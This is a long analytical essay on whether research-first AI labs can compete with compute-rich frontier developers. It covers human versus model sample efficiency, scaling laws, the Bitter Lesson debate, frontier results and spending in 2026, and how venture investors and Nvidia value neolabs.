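The premise that better methods must exist depends on a comparison with people. Patel gave the numbers in a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI* (originally titled *The sample efficiency black hole*). Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words per waking hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood (2,000 words × 16 waking hours a day × 365 days × 18 years is about 210 million). Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million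 times.

Children learn to talk from much less data. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear 105 million words by the age of four, and suggests the true number is 10 to 100 times lower.

The first serious objection to this comparison is that people are born with some knowledge, thanks to evolution. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and monsters. The time people needed to finish rose from less than two minutes to more than 20. The changes had little effect on a learning program that had never relied on knowledge of such objects. Part of what looks like fast learning is therefore knowledge that people already had, whether from evolution or from childhood.

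Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain anything like a trained model. Its 3 billion base pairs amount to about 0.75 gigabytes at two bits each, while a frontier model is terabytes in size. Evolution could have supplied a good way of learning, but people must acquire most of their knowledge during their lives. Sutskever adds that evolution had no time to prepare people for mathematics or programming. If people learn even these quickly, he says, they "might have just better machine learning, period." This argument is the best support for the premise, although someone learning to program still draws on language and years of schooling.

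Another difficulty is that words are only a small part of what a child takes in. The LessWrong essay estimates that each optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying 10 bits a second. Allowing for the overlap between the eyes, that comes to 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10^15 bits over the 200 million seconds a child has been awake by the age of 12. At about 4 bits per token, 40 trillion tokens of text hold 1.6 × 10^14 bits, so the child has received about 15 times as much information as the model.

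| What is counted | Person | Language model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, by adulthood (Patel) | 200 million | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | Person gets 50,000 to over a million times less |
| All senses, as tokens, by adulthood (Patel) | Tens to hundreds of billions | Tens to hundreds of trillions | Person gets about 1,000 times less |
| Vision, in bits, by age 12 (*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*) | 2.4 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^14 | Person gets about 15 times more |

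The answer changes so much because raw sensory data is extremely repetitive. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) gives the example of someone sitting in a room looking at a computer screen. An image or a sound usually contains no more useful information than a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Blind and deaf people provide better evidence than any of these calculations. They miss much of this sensory data but are no less capable in general, so it probably isn't the main reason people learn so well.

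### Would a bigger model close the gap?

The brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses, or connections between nerve cells. The largest frontier models are estimated to have around 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Larger models need less data to reach a given error, so perhaps models only need to grow to learn from as little data as people do. If so, sample efficiency would be an argument for scale.

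The Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, gives a way to test this. It separates the effects of model size and data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is again the error, E is its floor, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. A larger model reduces only the middle term. When a developer divides compute optimally between model size and data, the middle term is β/α, or about 0.82, times the last one. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term, so the last term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the total error. The developer could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

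Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether", since a tenfold saving is tiny compared with a thousandfold or millionfold gap. The conclusion holds for models that follow this law. But commenters on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay pointed out that people are much worse than models at predicting the next token, so error on that task is an odd basis for comparing the two. Another commenter argued that a model might start learning new tasks much faster once its error passed some threshold, which the formula would not show.

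Models already learn quickly from examples in their instructions. A frontier model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one such example, without any change to its parameters. Gwern lists narrow comparisons in which neural networks learn about as efficiently as people. In one, a model learned to translate a language from a single grammar book.

A model cannot easily keep what it learns this way. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token it has read in a session, or about 320 gigabytes for a million tokens. In training, by contrast, its parameters can store only 0.075 bits per token, so the model has to compress what it reads. The labs working on continuous learning are looking for a way to permanently store what a model learns quickly during a session.

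### Less data, but perhaps more compute

The main conclusion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* is that a method that needs less data does not necessarily need less compute. The paper argues that large improvements in sample efficiency are possible, but that most will probably require more compute than frontier systems now use. EfficientZero V2, for example, beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. It did this by learning a simulation of each game and practising in it, with many simulated moves for each real one.

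Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain might inform AI, takes nearly the opposite view. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a system with human-level intelligence from scratch. He bases this mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does, and sample efficiency is only a minor part of his case. The LessWrong essay estimates that training would take at least a thousand times more compute than the best consumer card offers. Nobody has built such a system, so no experiment has settled the disagreement.

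Sutskever doesn't claim to know the answer. He considers people proof that better learning is possible, but warns that human neurons may "do more compute than we think", which would make the task harder. Gwern suggests saving both data and compute by training an extremely large model for relatively few steps and changing its parameters a great deal at each one, but calls the idea "unlikely". The comparison with people is good evidence that better learning methods exist, but we can learn little from it about whether a small lab could afford to run them.

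Frontier developers might not need human sample efficiency, because a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, while a person's education benefits only one worker. If training costs $1 billion and the model handles 10 billion sessions, it adds ten cents to the cost of each. Patel accepts that this makes wasteful training profitable for common tasks, but he worries about skills for which little data exists, such as knowing how one company works. Cursor, a programming tool, updates one of its models from users' behaviour, but the model learns the same thing from more than 400 million requests a day. A single employee's work would provide far too little data for current methods.

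The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected to the essay's emphasis on sample efficiency. In a reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he compared it to a career spent working on weaknesses instead of building on strengths. He argued that the human brain shows efficient learning is possible, but that matching it might take $100 trillion of research, and existing methods will transform the economy without it. Patel agreed that the labs should keep scaling, but defended the comparison with the brain as a guide to what AI still lacks. He added that if inefficient models are already this useful, efficient ones would be much more powerful. The two disagree mostly about timing, which matters a great deal to a company that depends on investors' money.

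### More companies than ideas

Sutskever's last premise, about competition, is that the success of scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and left "more companies than ideas by quite a bit." Pre-training was a low-risk investment because companies knew that more data and compute would produce a better model, and nobody can promise the same of research. According to Hooker, scaling also limited the supply of ideas, because the cost of large models shut universities out of much of the field and industrial labs stopped publishing to protect their advantage.

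If ten companies use the same recipe, an eleventh needs a cluster as large as theirs to match them. Sutskever says that when everyone works within one paradigm, compute becomes one of the big differences between them. A better method could let the eleventh company compete with a smaller cluster until its rivals learn the method, but Sutskever expects new ideas to spread in some form. When a company releases something new, he says, others learn that "something different is possible" and try to work out how. He thinks the companies will probably converge on the same technical approach eventually, which would make a small lab's lead temporary.

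Patel asked how SSI would recognise the next great idea among 50 candidates without a frontier developer's compute. Sutskever answered that the gap between SSI and its rivals is smaller in research spending than in total spending. He said rivals use much of their compute to serve customers, employ engineers and salespeople, and devote some of their research to product features. SSI had raised $3 billion at the time and had none of these costs. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI alone spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments.

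If SSI had spread its $3 billion over three years and spent all of it on research compute, it would have had $1 billion a year. OpenAI spent perhaps eleven times that on compute in 2025, but about half went to inference. Without inference, the gap is between fivefold and sixfold. Sutskever is right that total spending exaggerates the difference, but it remains large even on assumptions that favour SSI.

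He replied that large companies divide their research compute among many projects and kinds of data. If OpenAI split its budget equally among six programmes, SSI could match any one of them by concentrating on a single idea. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because neither company publishes how it divides its compute. A large company can move compute to a promising project, whereas SSI has to raise more money.

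Sutskever notes that AlexNet and other past breakthroughs needed little hardware, and says SSI has enough compute to prove that its approach is correct. He concedes that much more compute helps build the best possible system. SSI's later agreement with Nvidia for more compute is consistent with both statements. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* warns that a shortage of compute could make new algorithms harder to find.

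Frontier developers also hope to use their clusters to produce ideas. According to Patel, they plan to automate AI research and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Forethought expects something like this to work, though a lack of training data on newly invented techniques would slow it down. If it works, ideas will no longer be scarce for the companies with the most compute.

Sutskever forecasts a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. He thinks companies that stay with current methods could still earn "stupendous" revenue, though perhaps not profits, even if their progress slows. A research-first lab may therefore have to raise money for a decade or more while its rivals fund their research partly from sales.

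## The case for scale, and for pursuing both

The best-known argument for scale is historical and comes from Rich Sutton, who helped to invent reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have proved most effective in the end, by a large margin. He attributes this to Moore's law, or more broadly to the exponential fall in the price of computing. Researchers usually plan as if their compute will stay fixed, in which case building human knowledge of a problem into a program is one of the few ways to improve it. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more compute becomes available, and programs that can use it pull ahead.

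Sutton gives four examples. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching ahead through enormous numbers of possible moves, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to program human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later, except that the winning programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, entries with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation. In computer vision, researchers once designed programs to look for edges and cylinders, but neural networks that learn from examples now do much better.

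Four successes chosen in hindsight can't show how often extra compute failed to help. The vision example is also weaker than the others because, as Sutton acknowledges, modern networks still use convolution, a human-designed method that applies the same small filter across a whole image. Still, the four fields are quite different, and in each one many experts expected the opposite result.

Sutton's essay singles out two kinds of algorithms, search and learning, because they keep improving as compute grows. Some readers take the essay to mean that algorithms don't matter, a misreading he corrected in a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. "You need fancy algorithms," he said, as long as they "will scale with computation."

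Investors can judge a research-first lab's idea by whether its benefit lasts as compute increases. If a method helps only when compute is limited, the history Sutton describes suggests that growth in compute will eventually make it irrelevant. If the benefit lasts, the method could be worth most to the company with the largest cluster.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

People often cite *The Bitter Lesson* to justify building ever larger language models, but Sutton is not convinced that such models are a good example of it. When Patel asked him about this in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, he answered that language models do use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge." He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. On the Sequoia podcast, he called language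 models both a positive and a negative example, because they improved enormously by absorbing the internet and then the internet's finite size began to limit them.

Developers hope to get round that limit with synthetic data, which they generate themselves. Sutton calls this "a big mistake." He and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulation of it, and that people still have to decide which data is worth generating. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Somebody would have to work out the right training data before the drone could learn from it. When Sequoia Capital's host objected that self-driving car companies have trained successfully in simulation, Javed replied that teams of engineers had to keep correcting the simulators. For text, at least, "a big mistake" seems too strong, given how well synthetic documents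 worked in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

Patel's more basic objection to Sutton was that supporters of scaling also expect most future compute to go into learning from experience, starting from a language model. Sutton accepted that this could work in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge have always become attached to it and lost to people with more scalable methods. Patel pointed to language models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because a system doesn't have to discover the rules by trying things in the world.

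Sutton and Javed have since founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. One of their methods, continual backprop, addresses a weakness of ordinary training, which starts with random weights and gradually loses the variety they provide. The method keeps adding units with fresh random weights, and training keeps the useful ones.

Oak Lab's long-term target is a model with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed admits that this is impossible with current hardware. Sutton answers that if computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needed 2,000 watts today would be on course to reach 20. Javed also says that developers couldn't just add the lab's algorithms to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the start. Someone would have to train a foundation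 model from scratch. Even a research programme aimed at extreme efficiency therefore depends on better hardware and probably on at least one large training run.

### Why frontier developers fund both

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reached a view similar to Sutton's two years before *The Bitter Lesson*. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with Patel, he called it the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In this view, "all the cleverness, all the techniques" matter much less than seven basic factors: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at any scale, and two kinds of numerical stability. Despite the name, most of these factors concern data and methods, and somebody had to find a goal that scales and a way to keep a huge training run stable.

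Anthropic also constantly searches for better methods. Amodei calls the resulting compute-equivalent gain a "compute multiplier". In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he writes that every frontier developer regularly finds such multipliers. Small ones of about 1.2 are frequent, medium-sized ones of about 2 are occasional, and very large ones of about 10 are rare. Small gains compound quickly if they are independent, since four multipliers of 1.2 together make one of about 2.1.

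Amodei illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Each tenfold increase in training cost then adds 20 percentage points, and each doubling adds about 6. The table extends the example to two sizes of multiplier.

| Training budget | Old method | With a multiplier of 2 | With a multiplier of 10 |
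|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | 26% | 40% |
| $10 million | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| $100 million | 60% | 66% | 80% |

A company that doubles its budget and finds a method with a multiplier of 2 has four times as much effective compute. But the gains in score only add, because the better method gives 6 points at every budget and the next tenfold increase in spending gives 20 points with or without it. So the example doesn't by itself show that algorithms make compute more productive.

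Amodei argues that better algorithms and larger clusters are complements because more capable models are so valuable. He says a further factor of 10 might be the difference between an undergraduate's skill and a PhD's. Customers would pay so much for that improvement that a company that finds an efficiency multiplier will "spend more, not less, on training models." The companies with the largest clusters also have the strongest reason to pay for efficiency research, because a multiplier of 2 saves $5 million on a $10 million model and $50 million on a $100 million one.

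Amodei's argument depends on demand, and he has a commercial interest in making it. But spending so far fits the prediction. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the cost of computing is falling quickly while use grows even faster, so total spending keeps rising. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

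Diminishing returns are another reason to pay for research as well as chips. In the interview with Patel, Amodei imagined a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training. Raising training's share to 70% would cost $20 billion and give the company 1.4 times as much training compute. On the scale in the table, that is worth about 3 points, half the gain from a single multiplier of 2. Amodei said the company might do better to spend the $20 billion on serving customers or hiring stronger engineers. Patel thought a company expecting such rapid progress should put well over half of its compute into research, even if that reduced profits. Amodei replied that a company without revenue couldn't buy the next year's compute.

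New training methods give a small lab its best chance to compete, though perhaps a brief one. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that reinforcement learning for reasoning was at such an early stage that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore build good reasoning models if they started from a strong pre-trained model. He expected this period to end as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars. A year later he told Patel that performance after reinforcement learning was improving with the logarithm of training time on a wide range of tasks, as it had in pre-training.

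### The record in 2026

As of early December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4. No research-first lab has released a model that ranks with them. This is the simplest evidence for scale, because all three companies have far more compute than any research-first lab.

Compute is a poorer guide among the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's own figures for electric power into the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. According to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI has presented its lead to investors as an advantage over Anthropic.

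Yet Anthropic's Fable 5.2 did better than Astra when Epoch AI tested six models on work from its own staff, in a November 2026 report listed in *Our latest work*. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Anthropic may have narrowed the gap in compute during 2026, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, it suggests that data, methods and choice of priorities can outweigh a moderate difference in compute between companies that both have a lot of it.

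The year's mathematical results show what large amounts of compute can do after training. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all the agents worked throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent. We can't tell from this total how many agents were needed, or whether a better search method would have needed only a hundred.

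The origin of the ideas behind the proof is also in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, a human idea about where to look helped the agents.

In November Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily to prove that the same breakdown can happen with no outside force. On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge described guiding the approach until the model pulled ahead near the end. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture,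 a major problem in topology.

These results make it hard to argue that companies with large clusters have stopped making progress, but they are weaker evidence that the clusters caused it. Frontier developers increased compute, improved their data and adopted new kinds of reinforcement learning over the same years, and no outsider can repeat the 2026 work with the old methods on the new chips. Mathematics also suits search and learning unusually well because software can check each step of a formal proof. Sutton argued on Sequoia Capital's podcast that the effect of each step in a proof is known in advance, whereas a robot or an office assistant has to learn what its actions will do.

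### What the clusters cost

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together they plan to spend up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Axios notes that some of this money goes toward leases and power contracts for future data centres, and some toward maintaining existing systems, rather than chips for immediate use. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers.

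Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, Anthropic spends roughly as much in a year as all the labs in Radical Ventures' count have raised since 2024, although a large part of its compute serves customers.

Anthropic is also spending heavily on methods. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for its stock market listing, describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it can't do this. OpenAI, which has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026 according to Epoch AI, also puts much of its compute into research.

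The strategy has financial risks. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5 billion of compute bought on short notice turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss. Revenue rose to $17 billion, but growth slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic's commitments to buy compute had reached $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

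Amodei told Patel in February that a developer has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead, and that if it bought $1 trillion of compute a year and its revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Anthropic can pay for now. It had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion in October, by Mowshowitz's reading, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. But a company with these commitments needs its revenue to keep growing fast, while a research-first lab with 50 employees can survive several disappointing years.

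### Progress in 2025 with little more training compute

Models improved a good deal in 2025 even though the compute used to train them grew little. Epoch AI thinks improved data is probably a better explanation than methods whose benefits grow with scale. Supporters of research-first labs can fairly say that frontier developers made a year of progress, most prominently with GPT-5, without the next giant training run.

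However, a developer can test many more ideas while keeping its final training run the same size, and OpenAI's total computing capacity was growing rapidly at the time. Making better data can also take compute, which, as with distillation, isn't counted in the final model's training compute.

A model's total training cost can also hide rapid scaling in one stage of training. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on pre-training and $100,000 on reinforcement learning. Raising the reinforcement learning budget to $10 million scales that stage a hundredfold but increases the total cost by only about 20%. Something like this probably happened in 2025, since Amodei wrote at the start of that year that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning. A developer can scale reinforcement learning this way only while it is a small part of the total cost. Once it costs as much as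 pre-training, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning spending makes the whole model more than five times as expensive.

The objection is therefore right that progress doesn't always require a much larger training run. A new training method and better data made large gains possible at nearly the same size. But this doesn't show that a lab could have made those gains with little compute overall. Showing that would require an example of a developer that kept up with the frontier while its total research compute stayed flat, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold.

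## Why investors fund labs without products

Venture capital firms have little experience funding research alone. Universities and corporate groups such as DeepMind used to do the most ambitious AI research, while startups looked for ways to sell the results, according to Kate Clark's Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion between OpenAI's founding and the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Radical Ventures estimates that neolabs raised about seven times that in one year.

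Investors have publicly explained some of their reasons, and their other holdings suggest more. Most of the explanations come from firms that had just bought shares, and several are also recruitment notices, so they probably leave out the less flattering motives.

### A small chance of a very large return

Radical expects most neolabs to fall short of the frontier, but thinks the one that gets there "may justify the entire portfolio." Investors cite OpenAI and Anthropic, now worth hundreds of billions of dollars each, as precedents. Sequoia's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* applies similar reasoning within a single lab, arguing that a research-first lab should try many ideas that each have a low chance of working, including some that take five to ten years.

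Investors can break even on average by funding labs that have only a small chance of success. Flapping Airplanes, the lab working on sample efficiency and faster chips, raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a reported valuation of $6 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the October investors own a sixth of the company. Suppose success would make the company worth $300 billion and failure would make it worthless. The investors' share would be worth $50 billion if the company succeeded, which is 50 times what they invested, so they would break even on average with a 2% chance of success.

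This assumes the company never sells more shares. But a lab that finds a better learning method may need a large cluster to make full use of it. Suppose Flapping Airplanes has to raise $20 billion for compute, and investors value it at $20 billion just before the sale. The buyers would get half the company, halving every earlier stake. The October investors would then hold a twelfth, worth $25 billion if the lab succeeds, and would need a 4% chance of success to break even.

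The price at which the lab sells those shares makes a big difference:

| Valuation just before raising $20 billion | Share of the company sold | October investors' remaining stake | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale needed | None | 16.7% | 2% |
| $60 billion | 25% | 12.5% | 2.7% |
| $20 billion | 50% | 8.3% | 4% |
| $5 billion | 80% | 3.3% | 10% |

A lab with convincing results can fund its cluster by selling investors a modest share of the company, but one that still has only a promising idea may have to sell most of it.

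Investors also want more than their money back. To earn 15% a year for ten years, they would need about four times what they put in, which raises the required chance of success from 2% to 8%, or from 4% to 16%. Nobody outside the company can tell whether its real chance is nearer 2% or 16%, because it has published no results.

*The Virgin Unicorns* makes a similar calculation for twelve labs that were together worth about $127 billion in May 2026. If an investor owned the same share of each and eleven failed, the twelfth would have to be worth about $1.3 trillion for the investor to make ten times its money. For the investor to break even, the twelfth would need to be worth only $127 billion, less than OpenAI or Anthropic is worth today. Both calculations leave out dilution, which shrinks early investors' stakes when a company sells new shares.

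Investors can report a profit long before any of this happens. The January investors in Flapping Airplanes paid $180 million at a $1.5 billion valuation, which would give them 12% of the company. The October round would have cut that to 10%, worth $600 million at the new price. On paper, they had more than tripled their money in nine months, though they would have to sell their shares to turn the gain into cash. Index Ventures, Sequoia and GV (Alphabet's venture capital arm) invested in both rounds, so some of the firms that gained from the higher price had also agreed to pay it. Index, which co-led the October round, had raised $2 billion in August to back more AI companies, according to Stanciuc.

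### Betting on people

When a lab has no product, investors assess its founders. Index Ventures' *Taking Flight* says that with some entrepreneurs "it doesn't matter what they're building", and includes Ben and Asher Spector of Flapping Airplanes among them. One Index investor had known Asher since they were students at Harvard. Another met Ben by chance in a professor's office, went for a two-hour walk with him and then called a colleague to say Ben was "a sensation".

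The usual argument for paying so much is that very few people have led a major advance in AI. Clark reports that the heads of the largest technology companies have offered individual experts more than $300 million. *The Virgin Unicorns* concludes that investors are "pricing CVs, not products," after finding that the founders of nearly all twelve labs on its list came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Stanford or Berkeley.

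Flapping Airplanes doesn't fit that description. Its founders were 21, 25 and 26 when it raised money in January, and Sequoia praises them for avoiding "brand name" researchers. David Cahn, the Sequoia partner who backed the lab, told Clark that people in their mid-20s have historically done the best science. He gave Einstein as an example, but one physicist is weak evidence for a claim about the history of science.

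Ben Spector has a record of finding talented people. He founded Prod, a student-run incubator that helped start companies including the maker of the programming tool Cursor. GV's *Better Wings* puts the combined value of the companies Prod supported at more than $50 billion. This is good evidence that he can recruit people and help build companies, but not that his team will find a new way for machines to learn.

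### Insurance for other holdings

In its post, GV attacks the "scale orthodoxy" of the large labs, although its parent company owns one of them. GV also points out that firms that backed the incumbent labs are backing Flapping Airplanes, and takes this as a sign that AI still has room for new companies. But the same firms may want a hedge (an investment that pays off if their main holdings lose value), though none of them uses that word.

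A fund that owns $1 billion of shares in a frontier developer could invest $20 million in a research-first lab as a hedge against a new learning method that would halve the value of those shares. If the method arrived and the lab's shares rose 25-fold, the gain would roughly cover the $500 million loss. A lab valued at $6 billion when the fund invested would have to reach about $150 billion, or more if it issued new shares along the way.

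The hedge works only if the new method makes large clusters less valuable. If frontier developers can use the method to get more from their clusters, the fund's main holding may rise in value, and the fund didn't need the hedge. Sequoia, which has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, acknowledges in its post that research breakthroughs "make compute investments more efficient." If so, its stake in Flapping Airplanes is more like a second bet on AI than protection in case the first one fails.

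### Selling the team

A lab that never finds its breakthrough may still be valuable to another company. Radical describes a middle scenario, between reaching the frontier and closing down, in which a cloud company, frontier developer or large software company takes over the lab's staff and technology.

Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and employees receive anything. Flapping Airplanes has raised about $1.2 billion. If its shares carry this right, a sale at that price would repay every investor. The buyer would pay roughly $50 million for each of the lab's couple of dozen employees, which is a lot for mostly unknown researchers. If the lab had a one-in-four chance of such a sale after failing, the chance of success that the October investors need to break even would fall from 2% to about 1.5%.

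Radical warns that there are few natural buyers, since most of the big cloud companies already have a partner lab, and that regulators are examining these deals more closely. A buyer can also hire the team and license the technology without buying the company, which may leave investors with little or nothing. Microsoft used this structure in 2024 with Inflection AI, which had raised $1.5 billion. *The Virgin Unicorns* describes what remained of Inflection as a shell.

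The simplest way to get a lab's researchers is to offer them jobs. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab lost co-founder Andrew Tulloch to Meta in October 2025 and two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, to OpenAI in January 2026. Clark reports that the lab had recently been seeking funding at a valuation of up to $50 billion. As of May, its last confirmed valuation was still $12 billion, though the departures may not be why it hadn't risen.

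Daniel Gross, one of the three founders of Safe Superintelligence (SSI), left in June 2025, two months after investors valued the company at $32 billion. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) reports that Ilya Sutskever then became chief executive and the third founder, Daniel Levy, became president. SSI won its largest investment a year later. Its investors had mainly backed Sutskever, who stayed, so losing Gross probably mattered less than losing three founders did at Thinking Machines Lab.

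The departures have made investors warier. Dave Munichiello, a GV partner who backed Flapping Airplanes, told Clark that he wants to know whether founders will stay for ten years or "have four houses that they need to pay" for. Labs that hire young unknowns are somewhat protected because rivals are less likely to offer them $300 million, but such offers will become more likely if their research goes well.

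### Nvidia's interest in its customers

Nvidia invests in neolabs more often than any venture capital firm does, according to Radical, and it owned shares in nine of the twelve labs in *The Virgin Unicorns*. Seetharaman (2026) reported in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* that Nvidia agreed in July 2026 to invest $5 billion in SSI in exchange for shares. SSI expects the deal to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*.

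According to 智东西, Nvidia said it made the deal after closely examining SSI's secret research. The two companies also plan to use SSI's ideas to develop Nvidia's current and future computing platforms. A chipmaker that knows early what kind of calculation the next learning method needs can design its chips for it.

Nvidia also gains a customer from a competitor. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that SSI had mostly used Google's chips, and describes the deal as part of a wider strategy of tying leading labs to Nvidia with money and compute. 余 also thinks Nvidia saw important progress at SSI. That is possible, and Nvidia knows far more about SSI's research than the public does. But Nvidia could have a good reason to invest even if it thought the research would probably fail, because some of the money comes back as chip sales.

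Critics call this circular financing. Suppose Nvidia invests $5 billion in a lab, which spends $3 billion of it on Nvidia chips that cost $0.9 billion to make. Nvidia reports $3 billion of sales and has spent a net $2.9 billion in cash for its $5 billion stake. Its accounts would show strong demand for chips, although Nvidia funded that demand itself. If the lab failed, Nvidia would lose both a customer and the value of its stake.

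The discount in this example disappears if chips are scarce. If another customer would have paid $3 billion for the same chips, Nvidia gained no extra sales by funding the lab, and the stake cost it the full $5 billion. The main benefit would then be a wider range of customers, including some that might otherwise have chosen Google's chips. *The Virgin Unicorns* overstates the case in saying that Nvidia can make these investments at almost no marginal cost.

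### What a headline figure can hide

A newspaper report that a lab has raised $1 billion at a certain valuation doesn't tell us when the money arrives, whether all of it is cash, or whether every investor paid the same price.

Biotechnology investors often release money in stages, each tied to a scientific result. *The Virgin Unicorns* describes biotechnology as the closest parallel to these labs, since drug startups also spend about a decade on research that will probably fail. It cites a Bentley University study of 319 biotechnology companies that went public between 1997 and 2016. More than half failed, yet the group created over $100 billion in value for shareholders.

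Investing in stages would greatly lower the chance of success that Flapping Airplanes' investors need to break even. Suppose they paid $250 million at first and the other $750 million only if early results looked good, and the chance of that was 20%. On average they would spend $400 million. If success still returned $50 billion, the break-even chance would fall from 2% to 0.8%.

According to *The Virgin Unicorns*, investors in these labs usually hand over one large sum instead of tying payments to milestones. Famous founders can refuse conditions when many firms want to invest. It is also hard to define a good early result. A trial can show whether a drug shrinks tumours, but a learning method that works on a small model may not work on a large one. Separate funding rounds give investors some of the same protection as milestones. SSI raised its money in three rounds, so its first investors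 did not have to commit the whole sum at the start, but no published milestone separated the rounds.

Part of an investment in a lab may be computing capacity rather than money. Radical says that compute deals with cloud companies and chipmakers are now a standard part of financing for AI developers, and that guaranteed access to compute for several years is now harder to get than capital. If an investor pays for $1 billion of shares with $400 million in cash and $600 million in computing credits, the lab can use only the cash for salaries. The credits may also tie it to one supplier, and they are worth less than $600 million if the lab could have rented the same machines for less elsewhere.

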